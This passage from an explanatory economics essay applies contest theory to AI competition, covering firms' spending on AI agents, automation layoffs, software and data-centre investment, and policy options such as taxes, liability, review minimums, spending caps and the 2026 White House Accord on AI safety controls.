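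Comparing a single firm that stands to gain 100 with an industry whose members share a gain of 100 could distinguish the two explanations. If diminishing value is the cause, the single firm should spend little too. If free-riding is the cause, it should spend much more than the industry. In AI delegation, a contract or a trading profit usually goes to one firm, so if lobbyists spend little mainly because others share the benefit, their spending is a poor guide to what firms will spend on such prizes.

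## When is the prize not fixed, or the spending not wasted?

Most of what firms spend on AI also produces something, so even an exact figure for that spending would not measure what society loses. A firm that uses AI agents to win customers usually gives them better software too. If firms together spend as much as the prize is worth, they compete away their own profit, but buyers may gain more than the firms lose. Competition can also shrink the prize, in which case the firms' spending understates their loss.

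### A prize that grows with effort

Corchón lets the prize depend on what the rivals do:

V = V₀ + a · (total effective effort)

Here V₀ is the prize's value if nobody makes any effort, and a is the value that each unit of effective effort adds to it. In the raffle, effective effort is the same as effort. The prize is fixed when a = 0. Corchón proves that rivals make more effort when a is larger. He rules out values of a so high that extra effort is always profitable, since firms would then expand without limit.

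For n identical firms in a raffle, each paying c per unit of effort, Corchón's equilibrium condition gives

x = V₀(n−1)/(n²(c−a))

This is the formula for a fixed prize with c − a in place of c. A firm that makes a tenth of the total effort expects a tenth of the prize, including a tenth of any growth in it. That tenth of the growth equals the amount the firm's own effort added, so the firm expects to recover an amount a of the cost c of each unit of effort.

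Suppose A and B divide a market instead of competing for a single contract. The market is worth 100 to them if they make no effort, each unit of effort costs 1, and better products bring in new customers. The results below, like those in the other examples with A and B, follow from the standard theory but are not published findings.

| Added to the prize per unit of effort (a) | Effort per firm | Total outlay | Prize | Dissipation rate | Each firm's gain |
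|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 67% | 25 |
| 0.9 | 250 | 500 | 550 | 91% | 25 |

The dissipation rate nearly doubles, but the firms are no worse off. In the last row they spend 500, which enlarges their market by 450. A high dissipation rate is therefore weak evidence of waste when effort can enlarge the prize.

Cheaper effort also now raises total spending instead of leaving it unchanged. If a is 0.25 and AI halves the cost of effort, c, from 1 to 0.5, total outlay rises from 67 to 100, while each firm still gains 25. Firms may therefore spend more on AI as it gets cheaper because their market is growing, not because their rivalry has become more wasteful.

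### When the firms' profits vanish and buyers gain

The prize counts only what the firms receive, so it leaves out b, the value of each unit of effort to buyers beyond what they pay for it. In the row where a = 0.5, each firm gains 25. If each firm must also pay 25 to enter the market, neither makes a profit, because the two spend 100 on effort and 50 on entry, which is the whole prize of 150.

A single firm that had the market to itself and charged the same prices would pay 25 to enter and make no effort, because a unit of effort costs 1 and returns only 0.5. It would keep 75. If b is 0.8, the 100 units of effort that A and B make are worth 80 to buyers, so society is 5 better off with the contest than with the single firm. If b is 0.5, buyers gain only 50 and society is 25 worse off, although the firms' accounts are the same as when b is 0.8.

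This comparison assumes that buyers use both firms' work, as they might in a shared market. A client with one contract to award uses only the winner's. Corchón makes a similar assumption about contests such as the choice of an Olympic host city, where he takes consumers to care only about the quality of the winner. In a raffle for a fixed prize of 100, the winner has made 25 units of effort if there are two firms, but only 9 if there are ten. Total outlay meanwhile rises from 50 to 90. Each unit of the winner's effort would have to be worth 2 to the client to justify the first contest, and 10 to justify the second. (If firms differ in ability, a larger field may at least contain a better one.)

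Buyers may also get less from AI-assisted effort than its results suggest. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models a contest with two kinds of effort. Creative effort depends on a contestant's own expertise, while mechanistic effort, such as writing standard code, depends mainly on rules that AI can follow. Both raise measured performance, but the organiser values only the creative kind. Competition leads less able contestants to put more into mechanistic effort than they would alone. Once AI is capable enough, mechanistic effort crowds out creative effort altogether, and the organiser can no longer tell from the results who is able.

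Qiu and his co-authors also measured both kinds of effort in nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. More able contestants put in about 50% more creative effort than less able ones and about the same mechanistic effort. These results support the distinction between the two kinds of effort, but they can't be used to test the predicted collapse because the competitions took place before the surge in generative AI that followed ChatGPT.

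### Payments that only change hands

Firms can lose nearly all their profit while using up almost no resources, as in Posner's example of an auctioned television licence. Suppose either A or B could earn 100 from a contract at the client's opening price, and they compete only by undercutting each other. The price falls by almost 100, so nearly all the profit goes to the client. This isn't strictly a contest, because the loser pays nothing, but the winner's accounts would show the same loss of profit as in a contest.

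A contest is harder to judge when rivals pay whoever awards the prize. Corchón discusses a 1989 study by Nugent and Sánchez of a long conflict in Spain between farmers and migrant shepherds over rights of way and pasture. The crown consistently favoured the shepherds, whose syndicate, La Mesta, paid it large amounts of gold. Some historians link Spain's decline to this policy. Nugent and Sánchez reply that in a contest, the side that values the prize more spends more and is more likely to win, so the crown's policy may have put the land to its best use.

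The gold was a transfer, regardless of who deserved the land. But La Mesta's payment shows only what the rights were worth to a well-organised group. Farmers who found it harder to act together could have lost rights that they valued more than La Mesta did.

An AI supplier's profit is likewise a transfer from A and B, but it is also a prize that other suppliers may compete for. Suppose the profit is 40 and two companies competed for it in a raffle. They would have spent 20 between them, so half of the apparent transfer from A and B was used up in the suppliers' earlier contest.

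### A prize that shrinks as firms act

Corchón doesn't consider negative values of a, but the same formula covers them. Suppose each unit of effort reduces the prize by 0.5, perhaps because automated sales messages drive customers out of the market. A and B each make 16.7 units of effort. Their outlay is only 33, but the prize falls to 83, and each still gains 25. Together they lose 50, as they would with a fixed prize, although the dissipation rate is now 40%. On average, each firm bears all the shrinkage its own effort causes.

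In *The AI Layoff Trap*, by contrast, laid-off workers spend less, and other firms can bear most of the lost sales. If each automated job lowers the sector's revenue by ℓ, and the sector has N equal firms, the firm that automates the job loses only ℓ/N of that revenue. In the paper, ℓ is the part of the worker's former wage that new work or benefits don't replace, multiplied by the fraction workers spend on the sector's products.

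Suppose two firms each earn a profit of 50. A firm that automates fully saves 60 in costs but lowers the sector's revenue by 80, and bears 40 of that loss. So it gains 20 whatever the other firm does, and the other firm loses 40.

| Who automates | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 |
| First firm only | 70 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 30 |

A monopolist would lose the full 80 in revenue, so it would keep its workers. With ten firms, each would lose only 8 of the 80 in revenue it destroyed, so the incentive to automate would be stronger.

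Both firms act and both end up worse off, as in a contest, but the mechanism is different. In the paper's main model, all firms sell the same amount at the same price, so automation takes no customers from a rival, and a firm automates only to cut its own costs. The loss comes from missing revenue rather than from spending, so a dissipation rate would not capture it.

If the price of AI falls so that each of the two firms saves 70 instead of 60, each ends up with 40 instead of 30 and keeps all of the extra saving. Equal rivals in a contest for a fixed prize would keep none of it.

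One extension does add a contest, by assuming that AI also lets firms produce more. Each firm's share of revenue then equals its share of total output, as in a raffle. Firms automate further to gain market share, but these gains cancel out once all of them have done so. The extra output also lowers prices, and by the paper's own account, its measure of welfare understates the benefit to consumers.

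The trap in the example depends on workers having spent most of their lost pay on the sector's own products. Their wages were 100, AI costs 40, and revenue falls by 80, so they must have spent 80 of the 100 on those products. If they had spent only 10, both firms would gain 50 by automating. The argument therefore fits makers of everyday consumer goods better than companies that sell software to businesses. But if each further task is harder to automate, firms automate somewhat too much even when the lost demand is small.

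*The AI Layoff Trap* also acknowledges that, in an economy without frictions, falling interest rates would restore the missing demand. Its result depends on something preventing this, such as rates already near zero or displaced workers who cannot borrow. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, including those created by data centre construction, demand would rise and firms would automate too little instead of too much. The paper argues that this is unlikely, because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting earnings losses.

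### Software: more code, but not more use

We can use software development to test whether more effort enlarges the prize. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

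| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gap between 180% more commits and 30% more releases is slightly overstated. Agents that work on their own can't publish a release, so they add to the commit figure but not the release figure. Excluding them, commits rise by about 140%.

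Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces and hardly at all in one. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased, and a larger share of them do not attract even a modest audience. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, also reports no matching rise in downloads or reviews.

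More apps competing for a fixed amount of users' attention would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between code and releases to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch, which would slow releases even if no developer had a rival. They suggest that usage may be flat because the extra apps are poor or because users take time to find them, but say they cannot separate these explanations with their data. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, where much of the benefit could lie.

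Commits also don't measure what developers spend. If AI cut the cost of a commit by 64%, developers could make 2.8 times as many for the same money. To calculate a dissipation rate, researchers would need to know how much time and money developers put in and what their apps earn.

Researchers could test for rivalry by checking what a new app's users used before. If most leave a similar app that served them just as well, the new app has mainly moved revenue between developers. If they stay longer, pay more or had used nothing similar before, the new app has created value. Researchers could also compare crowded app categories with nearly empty ones. A contest should increase effort more in the crowded categories, while slow human review should hold back releases in both.

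### Data centres: capacity or position?

AI companies build data centres partly to serve customers and partly to keep up with one another. Suppose, for illustration, that two companies each spend 100. Of each 100, 60 pays for capacity that customers value at least that much, 15 is profit for chip suppliers, and 25 pays for capacity built only to match the other company. The contest wastes 50 of the total 200. Of the rest, 120 is useful investment and 30 is a transfer to the suppliers, except for whatever they spent competing for that profit.

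The same spending can help a company compete for a prize and also produce something useful. A company may train a model to overtake a rival and then use it to sell a better service. It may also build computing capacity early to secure scarce power or chips, leave it idle at first, and use it to serve customers later.

Judging waste by the share of capacity in use could mislead in both directions. Idle machines may be a sensible reserve for growing demand, unlike the spare plant that Krueger's importers built to claim more licences. Busy machines may be running agents for A and B whose efforts to win the same contract cancel out. Researchers would need to know what customers use the capacity for, as well as how much they use. They would also need suppliers' profit margins, to separate transfers from real costs, and the resale value of unused equipment.

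How companies respond to a rival's expansion would be more informative. If a rival gets a power connection sooner than expected and can build a larger data centre, a company building only to meet demand should plan for slightly less capacity, because the rival will now serve some of the customers, while a company building for competitive position may plan for more. The reason for the rival's expansion matters. If the rival builds more after seeing strong orders, other companies may expand only because they have learned that demand is growing.

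## Which rules reduce the loss?

A rule can reduce the loss from a contest by changing what effort costs, who pays for the harm, which kinds of effort firms may use, or how much a small lead is worth. Some of these rules save no resources because they only redirect money that firms would have spent anyway, and a cap on spending can even increase total spending. The examples with firms A and B follow from the standard theory and are not published findings. Unless stated otherwise, they assume two equal firms in a raffle for a prize of 100.

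### Taxes on effort

Suppose the government charges a tax of t on each unit of effort, so that a unit costs c + t instead of c. Equal rivals pay the same total whatever a unit costs, so they still pay r(n−1)V/n between them. But the government now receives part of it:

Tax revenue: [t/(c+t)] · r(n−1)V/n

Resources used up: [c/(c+t)] · r(n−1)V/n

| Tax per unit (c = 1) | Effort per firm | Resources used up | Tax revenue | Each firm's expected gain |
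|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 25 |

A tax of 4 cuts the social loss from 50 to 10, because the revenue is a transfer, and leaves the firms no worse off. A higher tax always looks better here, but only because effort just decides who wins. If each unit of effort cost 1 and were worth 1.2 to buyers, a tax of 1 would remove 25 units of useful effort and make society 5 worse off.

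The tax also has to apply to both firms. If only A pays a tax of 1, its chance of winning falls to a third and its expected gain falls to 11, while B's expected gain rises to 44. A country that taxes only its own firms may therefore help foreign firms win the prize.

A tax on one kind of effort can increase the social loss if it pushes firms toward a more harmful kind. Suppose firms can gain speed by buying compute at 0.5 per unit or by cutting human review. Removing y units of review causes an expected harm of 0.04y², and the firm bears a quarter of it. Without a tax, each firm removes 25 units of review and buys 25 units of compute, and the social loss is 75. With a tax of 0.1 per unit of compute, each firm removes 30 units of review and buys only about 12 units of compute. The social loss rises to 84 because the extra harm from cutting review exceeds the savings on compute.

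The government could instead charge firms for entering. With free entry and an entry cost of 4, five firms enter and use up the whole prize. With an additional fee of 21, only two would enter. They would spend 50 on effort and 8 on real entry costs, so the social loss would fall from 100 to 58, and the government would collect the other 42. The client would have fewer firms to choose from.

In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda, one of Bueno de Mesquita's co-authors, similarly suggests that a government might limit the number of competing AI firms and then support those that remain, instead of taxing or restricting their resources. Polborn's separate model gives a reason for caution about limiting competitors, because in that model the risk of catastrophe is highest with two firms.

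A tax on automation to correct the layoff trap would stop firms from automating jobs when the lost demand outweighs the saving, whereas a tax on effort in a contest mostly turns waste into revenue.

### Liability for harm

When firms compete by cutting review, liability rules can raise s, the share of the harm that the firms bear. If firms bear all the harm they cause, the social loss falls from r(n−1)V/(ns) to r(n−1)V/n, or from 200 to 50 if s starts at 0.25. Some loss remains because each firm still accepts some harm, at its own expense, to improve its chance of winning. If courts set damages at twice the harm, the firms would still pay 50 but cause only 25 of harm, and the extra 25 in damages would work like a tax.

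Liability can reduce the loss by more than this if firms have other ways to compete. In an earlier example, each firm had 60 units of speed with full review in place, then removed 40 units of review. Once s reaches about 0.42, neither firm removes any review, and the loss falls from 80 to zero. In another example, firms could buy speed, in the form of compute, for 0.5 a unit or cut review at a harm of 1 a unit. Raising s from 0.25 to 0.4 changes nothing, because cutting review still costs firms less than compute. Above 0.5, firms keep all their review and buy compute instead, which reduces the social loss from 90 to 50.

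A court can't collect more than a firm owns. Suppose each unit of review removed adds a 0.1% chance of an accident that costs 1,000. A firm with assets of 250 then bears at most a quarter of the harm, even if it is liable for all of it. Compulsory insurance would pay the victims, but it would make the firm more careful only if the premium rose when the firm cut review, so the insurer would need to see how much review takes place. Victims must also be able to trace the harm to the firm. If they can do so only half the time, ordinary damages make the firm bear only half the expected harm (s = 0.5).

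These limits matter most for a catastrophe, which may leave no court and nobody to compensate. The government would have to charge labs for the risk in advance. Even if it priced each lab's own hazard perfectly, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall only to 33%, while a common rule on speed would reduce it to 6%.

### Minimum review

A minimum review rule limits how much autonomy firms may give their AI systems. Its effect depends on how autonomy combines with speed that firms buy in other ways, such as by adding compute. Let x be bought speed and y autonomy, and suppose that the two multiply each other:

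p_i = x_i^a·y_i^b / Σ_j x_j^a·y_j^b

The same steps as before give the firms' total outlay on each:

Outlay on speed: a(n−1)V/n

Outlay on autonomy: b(n−1)V/n

If the rule sets the same y for every firm, y cancels from the formula for p_i, so firms no longer compete on autonomy. Their spending on speed stays the same. For example, suppose a and b are both 0.5 and s is 0.25. Together, the firms spend 25 on speed and bear 25 in expected harm from autonomy. The full harm is 100, so the social loss is 125. A rule that limits autonomy to a tenth of its former level cuts the harm to 10 and the social loss to 35. Each firm's expected gain rises from 25 to 36, so both firms should want the rule as long as it binds them both.

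Now suppose that autonomy and bought speed are perfect substitutes, so only their sum matters. A unit of autonomy costs a firm 0.25 in expected harm, a unit of bought speed costs 0.5, and there is no limit on either. Without the rule, the firms rely entirely on autonomy and cause harm of 200, of which they bear 50. If the rule bans autonomy, they spend 50 on speed instead. The firms gain nothing from the rule, but the social loss falls from 200 to 50. If firms already bore all the harm, the rule would save nothing.

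The outcome is more favourable when extra speed is of little use without autonomy. If agents finish their work in seconds and then wait a day for approval, making them faster hardly helps, so requiring review also reduces spending on speed. Firms' compute budgets after such a rule would show which case applies. Spending on speed should rise if speed and autonomy are substitutes, stay the same if their effects multiply, and fall if the value of speed depends heavily on autonomy.

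Regulators would also have to check that people actually review the work, since counting approvals alone would miss the kind of decline in review comments that Bodkin and colleagues found. Requiring checks that prevent no harm would waste people's time.

### Caps on spending

A spending cap can increase total spending when rivals are unequal. Che and Gale showed this in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), using an all-pay auction between two lobbyists. Suppose A values the prize at 100 and B values it at 60. Without a cap, B would never spend more than 60, so A can always outspend it. B therefore stays out 40% of the time, which lets A spend less too. On average, A spends 30 and B spends 18.

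A cap of 29 prevents A from outspending B. B can spend 29 to tie with A and win half the time, which is worth 30. B now always competes, and A has to spend 29 just to tie.

| Cap on each rival's spending | Total outlay | A's chance of winning | Combined expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 70% | 40 |
| 35 | 48 | 70% | 40 |
| 29 | 58 | 50% | 22 |
| 20 | 40 | 50% | 40 |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 60 |

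Any cap between 24 and 30 raises total spending. A cap of 20 lowers it by 8, but B, who values the prize less, wins it more often, which offsets the saving. Only a cap below 20 raises the rivals' combined payoff.

Unequal access to AI has a similar effect. If AI halves firm A's cost of effort and both firms value the prize at 100, they spend a total of 50 on average. Capping effort at 49 units per firm would raise the total to 73.5.

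A cap can also bring in new rivals. Suppose a third firm values the prize at 57 and would stay out without a cap. With a cap of 18, it can share a three-way tie worth 19 to it, so it competes, and total spending is 54 instead of the 48 spent without a cap. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* reports that when American states limited contributions from political action committees, which raise money for campaigns, more committees formed, except where the caps were very strict. The paper explains this with a bargaining model, not an all-pay auction, so it is stronger evidence that caps bring in rivals than that Che and Gale's explanation is right.

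Che and Gale remark that limiting each firm's research spending could likewise raise total spending and bring an innovation sooner. A cap on each AI lab's research could therefore speed up development if it let weaker labs compete with the leader. But their result requires unequal rivals and a contest in which the highest effort is certain to win. If the rivals are equal, a binding cap reduces total spending. In a raffle, it reduces the total even if they are unequal, because the weaker rival never adds as much spending as the stronger one cuts.

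The result also requires a cap that nobody can exceed. In a reply to critics, Che and Gale (2006) report that Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein found no effect when rivals can exceed the cap at a gradually rising cost. Yet a draft of Kaplan and Wettstein's comment, also called *Caps on Political Lobbying*, says that such a cap reduces spending. Both can be true if one refers to lobbyists' total costs and the other to the amount that reaches the politician. Pastine and Pastine say that a cap changes neither lobbyists' costs nor the politician's decision when lobbyists can get round it by less efficient means and the politician has no preference between the lobbyists. Less of what they spend then reaches the politician. In that case, the cap would work like a tax on effort, except that the extra cost is wasted unless it is a fine.

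Other work is more favourable to caps. *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying* finds that tightening a binding cap always reduces expected spending if the politician prefers one side's policy. Matějka, Onderstal and de Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, find that a lower cap can raise spending in a particular contest but always lowers the amount expected beforehand. A regulator who doesn't know how unequal the rivals are can therefore expect a cap to reduce spending on average.

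### Making small leads matter less

Frequent batch auctions, which Budish and his co-authors proposed, remove most of the reward for being slightly faster than other traders. The exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at one price. Orders in the same batch compete on price rather than arrival time.

A small lead still helps if the batch closes after the faster firm's order arrives but before the slower firm's does. With batches of a tenth of a second, a lead of 10 millionths of a second matters only once in 10,000 times. If B takes 5 thousandths of a second to react, A's lead can matter at most 5% of the time, however much A spends, because A can never be further ahead than B's reaction time. If the profit is 100, being faster than B is worth at most 5.

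Two stock exchanges have used such rules. The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until it moved to continuous trading in March 2020. IEX, an American exchange, delays every incoming order by 350 millionths of a second, which gives it time to update the prices of certain waiting orders before a faster trader can trade against them. The delay doesn't change which of two incoming orders arrives first, but it reduces what traders can gain by being first. Researchers would need to compare what trading firms spent on speed with and without each rule to find out whether it saves resources.

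A client can do something similar by collecting quotes until a deadline instead of hiring the first acceptable bidder. Firms would then compete on price, which only transfers money, or on quality, which may be useful. But making a contest less decisive also reduces a better firm's advantage. If A's costs are half of B's, reducing r from 1 to 0.5 cuts total outlay from 44 to 24 but lowers A's chance of winning from 67% to 59%.

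Making the contest between AI labs less decisive could reduce the danger. In Gan's model, halving the contest sensitivity cuts the share of compute that labs put into capability research from 50% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Gan notes that an early lead matters less when customers can switch to a later model. Rules that make it easier to move data and software between AI suppliers might therefore slow the race, though Gan doesn't test any.

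### Agreements and verification

If A and B each agreed to spend 9 instead of 25, each would expect to gain 41 instead of 25. But if only A cuts its spending to 9, B's best response is to spend 21. B then wins 70% of the time and expects to gain 49, while A expects to gain only 21. One-sided restraint still reduces total spending from 50 to 30, but it leaves A worse off and B better off than when both spent 25. In Gan's model, too, restraint by a single lab achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule does.

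B has the same reason to break an agreement, since it can raise its gain from 41 to 49 by secretly spending 21. Suppose A and B compete for one contract after another, and once A discovers the cheating, both go back to spending 25 on every later contract. Then the agreement holds only if another contract is likely enough to follow each one.

| Contracts before A discovers the cheating | Chance of a further contract needed for the agreement to hold |
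|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 12 | 91% |

Verification therefore has to be fast and measure what the firms compete on. An inspector can check a limit on total compute by counting a lab's chips. To check a limit on capability research, the inspector also needs to know what the chips are running, since a lab could secretly switch them from serving customers to training a new model. The inspector must also see unreleased models, because a lab can gain a lead with models it hasn't released. Inspections could expose trade secrets, which gives labs a reason to resist them. If the rule doesn't bind foreign rivals, domestic labs are in the same position as A when it cuts its spending alone.

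Competition law is another obstacle to agreements among bidders to spend less. Their client may lose useful effort, and the bidders could use the same meetings to fix prices. Gan cites American guidance under which joint research ventures and standard-setting are judged by their overall effects, and argues for treating agreements on research pace and safety separately from agreements on prices or output. Gan adds that the model does not prove an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

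### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the Accord's four layers: controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee. The Accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements.

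In contest terms, the Accord is closest to a minimum review rule, but it sets no common minimum. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, and its rivals would have reason to do the same. Audits could also raise the borne share if customers saw the results and left careless suppliers, but Gan points out that the Accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

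None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops its models, so Gan expects no slowdown. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes Trump on the stakes: "you're probably not going to have a second place". Companies and states that believe this will compete as if in an all-pay auction.

The government has since begun to put the Accord into practice. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). By mid-October, the force had started work with a 120-day clock and told labs to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

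On 3 December, the task force and the companies set their first deadlines, which cover four central goals of the Accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

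These standards could bring the Accord closer to a minimum review rule if they are demanding and the same for every company. The deadlines still do not regulate how fast labs move. The Federal Trade Commission may matter more for the labs' speed, because it enforces competition law and could tell labs whether they may legally agree on a common pace. The Accord's text allows its four layers to become law later, but Gan notes that this would make the controls binding and still leave each lab free to choose its speed.
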